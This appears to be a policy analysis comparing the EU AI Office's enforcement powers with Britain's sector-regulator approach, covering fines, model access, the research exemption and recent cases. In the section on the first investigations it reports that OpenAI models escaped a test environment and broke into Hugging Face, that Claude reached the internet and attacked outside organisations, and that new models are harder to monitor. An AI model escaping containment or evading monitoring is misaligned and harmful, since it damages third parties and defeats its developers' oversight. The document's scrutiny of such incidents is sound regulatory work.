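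A statute does not address Frazier's concern that presidents have tightened their control over agencies, which *Slaughter* has strengthened further. An administration that wanted no AI regulation could leave the Under Secretary's post empty or appoint someone who never found an imminent risk. The bills have good protections against blocking too many models, including written reasons, hearings and judicial review, but fewer against failing to block a dangerous one, because under the July text the Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to.

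## The EU's AI Office and Britain's reliance on existing regulators

The European Union already has an office much like the ones the American bills would create. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer. In 2023 Britain decided against an AI regulator and asked its existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields.

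### An office inside the European Commission

The European Commission (2024) created the AI Office inside its own department for digital policy, not as an independent agency. The Office falls under that department's annual management plan and has no protected budget, so its resources depend on the department's other priorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act, in which every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States, would therefore also decide whether to fine a US company such as OpenAI.

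The European Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, according to a New York Times investigation from September that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. They worried about the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries did not follow.

In June the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists other units for robotics, innovation and health, and says the Office also promotes the use of AI across Europe. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs because they conflicted.

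The Commission, through the AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities mostly supervise products and uses. If a French bank screened job applicants with software that a Dutch firm built on an American company's model, national authorities would supervise the software and the bank's use of it, and the Commission would supervise the model. A board of representatives from the member states tries to keep national decisions consistent. But the EU has postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment until December 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well this division works.

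Responsibility is also split inside the Commission. One team oversees ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the AI Office oversees the models behind it. Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, a think tank, wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments, according to Uuk's summary of her analysis.

### From a question to a fine

The AI Act does not license general-purpose models. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but they don't need the Commission's approval to release it. An open letter to EU leaders, described in Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that these duties therefore rest on what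 companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

The Commission can begin with a formal request for information, which a company must answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if the company ignores it, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not replying.

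The Commission can also evaluate the model, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission's staff or outside experts can have at least as much access as the developer's own employees. They can require the company to switch off logging so that it cannot see which tests they ran. METR had to negotiate for its access to Anthropic, and this regulation would have given METR much of the access it lacked.

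The Commission must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months when it judges an outside expert's independence. This requirement could count against METR and other organizations that have worked with those developers.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the AI Act. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would depend only on the danger. The difference may be small in practice, because a dangerous release would often be evidence that the developer had failed to reduce the risk as the AI Act requires.

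The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

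Before fining a company, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents in the file without redactions. The company can also challenge the fine in the EU's courts. This procedure is much fairer to developers than the American government's improvised restrictions in June, mainly because anyone can read the rules in advance.

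### The first investigations

The Commission's powers took effect just after the first serious incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting platform. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with European copyright rules. The copyright questions were justified, since many developers had published little or nothing about their training data, but they show how much work the Office has besides safety.

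On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission was asking for more details, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

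Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not said that either company broke the law.

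### Whether the research exemption covers an escape

The Commission may not have the power to punish what happened, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. The incidents happened during such tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, also quotes him calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one a company has put into service.

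The Act's definitions support him. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and puts a system into service by supplying it for its intended purpose. An agent that breaks into Hugging Face against its developer's wishes fits neither definition.

The Commission's better argument may be that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and the provision was written for trials such as a hospital trying a new diagnostic tool on real patients. OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their tests away from real targets, so an accidental escape would be hard to describe as a real-world test.

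A Commission official told Euronews that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why the public would want someone to have jurisdiction, but it does not show that the Act provides it. On the official's reading, if two companies were equally careless about containment, the Act would cover only the one whose agent happened to reach a business with European customers. The Office would also have no authority to inspect a weak test environment until a model had escaped from it.

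A stronger argument concerns risk assessment rather than the escape. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Including development would be odd if nothing a company did at that stage could count. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is strongest if the company later sold the model in the EU, because the duties then clearly applied to it. A company would reply that the exemption limits the whole Act, including this duty, and that the duty begins only when a model reaches the market.

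Timing is also a problem. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, after the July attacks. A company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for something it did before that date. The Commission would then need to show that the failure continued into August, for instance because the company kept using the same faulty containment.

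Scannell probably has the better reading of the exemption as it applies to the escape itself. The Commission has a reasonable case if it focuses on risk assessment for models that the companies went on to sell. Only a court can settle what the exemption now means, but legislators could end the dispute sooner by stating that it does not cover tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems, at least for the most capable models. The July text of the FRONTIER Act avoids the dispute because an emergency order could cover a model still in development.

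Other bodies have used older laws. Bot Mutiny lists a lawsuit against OpenAI under California's computer crime law and a report that the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies on 14 October. The FTC did this without a dedicated AI law, less than a week after news of the European requests.

### Britain's five principles

In its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government asked regulators to apply five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and the chance to contest a decision and get redress. The principles had no legal force, so regulators had to apply them through the powers they already had. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) would deal with a chatbot's use of personal data, for example, and the medicines regulator with software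 that diagnoses disease.

The government's main reason was that an AI system's danger depends on its use. A program that misreads one image in a hundred may be fine for sorting holiday photographs but unacceptable for finding tumours, and the medicines regulator already knows how to judge the second case. Ministers also thought a new regulator for all AI would duplicate the work of existing ones and confuse businesses, and a detailed law would soon be out of date. The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept this approach for most uses of AI.

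The regulators received little extra money for regulating AI. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to build their expertise in AI. Divided equally among 13 regulators, that would be about £770,000 each, enough to employ perhaps eight specialists for a year. The House of Commons science committee called the sum clearly insufficient.

The arrangements for coordinating regulators were similarly modest. A team in the science department was to monitor risks across the economy. Four regulators, covering competition, finance, communications and data protection, already worked together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In April 2024, the forum used £2 million from the government to open a one-year pilot service for businesses with questions for more than one of these regulators. A company building a financial chatbot could get one answer about data protection and financial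 rules instead of writing to two regulators. This addressed the confusion that ministers feared a new body would cause, but the service was small and gave informal advice rather than binding decisions.

### What British regulators did with AI

The British government asked the main regulators to publish plans for AI by the end of April 2024, and they did. The plans mostly described existing powers and intended work, so they are weaker evidence of success than the regulators' cases.

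In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over My AI, a chatbot the company had added to its messaging app, which is popular with teenagers. The ICO thought Snap might not have properly assessed the risks to children's privacy. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. An existing regulator thus used ordinary data protection law to change how a company handled an AI product within seven months, though it did not show that children were safer as a result.

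A case in January 2026 showed both the speed of the approach and one of its gaps. People were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create sexualised images of real women and children, and were sharing them on X. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, a week after first contacting the company. It could do so because the Online Safety Act 2023 already covered illegal images on social media. The same model could make the same images in Grok's separate service, but Ofcom said it could not investigate images created there because of the way the law treated chatbots.

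The European Commission opened an investigation of X two weeks later, under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act. The AI Office made no obvious difference to the speed of the response in this case. Both regulators could act because each enforces a law about online platforms.

In finance, the Financial Conduct Authority helps firms test AI products and has said it does not need new rules for AI. The House of Commons Treasury Committee disagreed in January 2026. It accused the authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed consumers and the financial system to harm, and asked for stress tests based on AI. The financial regulators already had the powers and staff to run such tests but had chosen not to, so the committee was criticising their inaction rather than the lack of a regulator.

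### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The new government set out its programme in the King's Speech that July and said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the government's AI testing institute more independence.

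The bill was then delayed repeatedly. By the summer of 2025 ministers were reported to be planning a broader one that would also cover copyright, on which AI companies and artists strongly disagreed. At the start of 2026, eighteen months after the King's Speech, the government had published neither a bill nor the consultation it had promised. Instead, it had proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could test products under supervision with some existing rules relaxed.

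Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, wanted a new body sooner. His private member's bill would have created an AI Authority to check that existing regulators were taking account of AI, look for gaps between them and accredit independent auditors. The House of Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament was dissolved for the election. He introduced a similar bill in March 2025. His authority would have been more like a coordinator with a legal mandate than a licensing agency, so the government's objection that a new body would duplicate sector regulators applies only weakly.

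The best argument for a new regulator is that some harms fall outside every existing regulator's remit, so giving those regulators new principles to apply does not address them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in 2023 that large parts of the economy, including recruitment and employment, were unregulated or only partly regulated. A rejected job applicant can sue for discrimination, but she may not know that software rejected her, and no specialist regulator inspects recruitment software before employers use it.

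Britain's existing regulators, like those in the United States, have no clear power to stop a general-purpose model that is dangerous however it is used, and the AI Security Institute cannot block one either. Labour in effect accepted this when its manifesto promised rules for the most powerful models.

Creating a separate agency for that purpose might still waste scarce staff. Parliament could instead give the institute the right to test models before release, and give a minister or an existing regulator the power to act on the results. Companies might then be more guarded with the institute, but it would no longer need their consent to test their models.

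### Speed, expertise, gaps and burden

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its powers over general-purpose models began more than five years later. By then, agents that could break into outside companies had become one of the main concerns. Britain's regulators could act at once because they already had statutes, offices and lawyers. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in the autumn that the Commission's way of working was still unsuited to such fast-changing technology. If formal investigations open in December, they will come about five months after the July incidents.

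However, existing law made Britain faster only where it covered the problem. Ofcom acted against X within a week but would have needed a new law to act against Grok's separate service. The Commission, by contrast, has the power on paper to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model.

Britain has more expertise, because its testing institute has more than twice as many technical staff as the EU's safety unit has people. The EU has powers that Britain lacks, but too few people to use them. To catch up, it appointed 60 independent experts in June to advise on enforcement, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). In July, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU would increase its capacity to evaluate models, aiming to have it working by 2027. Until then, the Commission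 can demand access to a model's weights but may struggle to do much with them. For ordinary uses of AI, Britain's sector regulators probably know more than a central office could, although their £10 million in funding paid for few AI specialists.

Britain's approach is cheaper for firms because its principles created no new duties, whereas a developer in the EU has to document its model, summarise its training data and, for the most powerful models, assess systemic risks. OpenAI and Anthropic save less than this suggests, because they have to do this work for their European customers anyway. The saving matters more to a British company that sells only at home. But that company may still have to deal with several regulators, each with its own forms and interpretation of fairness, and a short-lived advice service does not remove that burden.

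For frontier models alone, the EU's arrangement is better designed because the AI Office has clear responsibility and legal access to the evidence. Britain's reliance on existing regulators is a more sensible starting point for AI in banks, clinics and schools, and the EU has partly accepted this by leaving most of those uses to national authorities. Neither has dealt properly with dangerous tests inside companies, which proved to be an urgent problem in 2026.

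The EU's powers are only four months old, so nobody can yet say whether they make models safer. The Commission has announced no compulsory evaluation, no order restricting a model and no fine for a safety failure. Developers may have improved their containment since July because of the Commission's questions, or because the incidents embarrassed them. Britain has a longer record, but it consists mostly of cases about privacy, competition and online content, and gives little evidence of how its regulators would handle a dangerous model. The Commission's first evaluation will probably be more informative than its first fine, because it would show whether the Office's staff can find a danger that the developer missed or did not report, whereas a fine could rest entirely on a company's paperwork.
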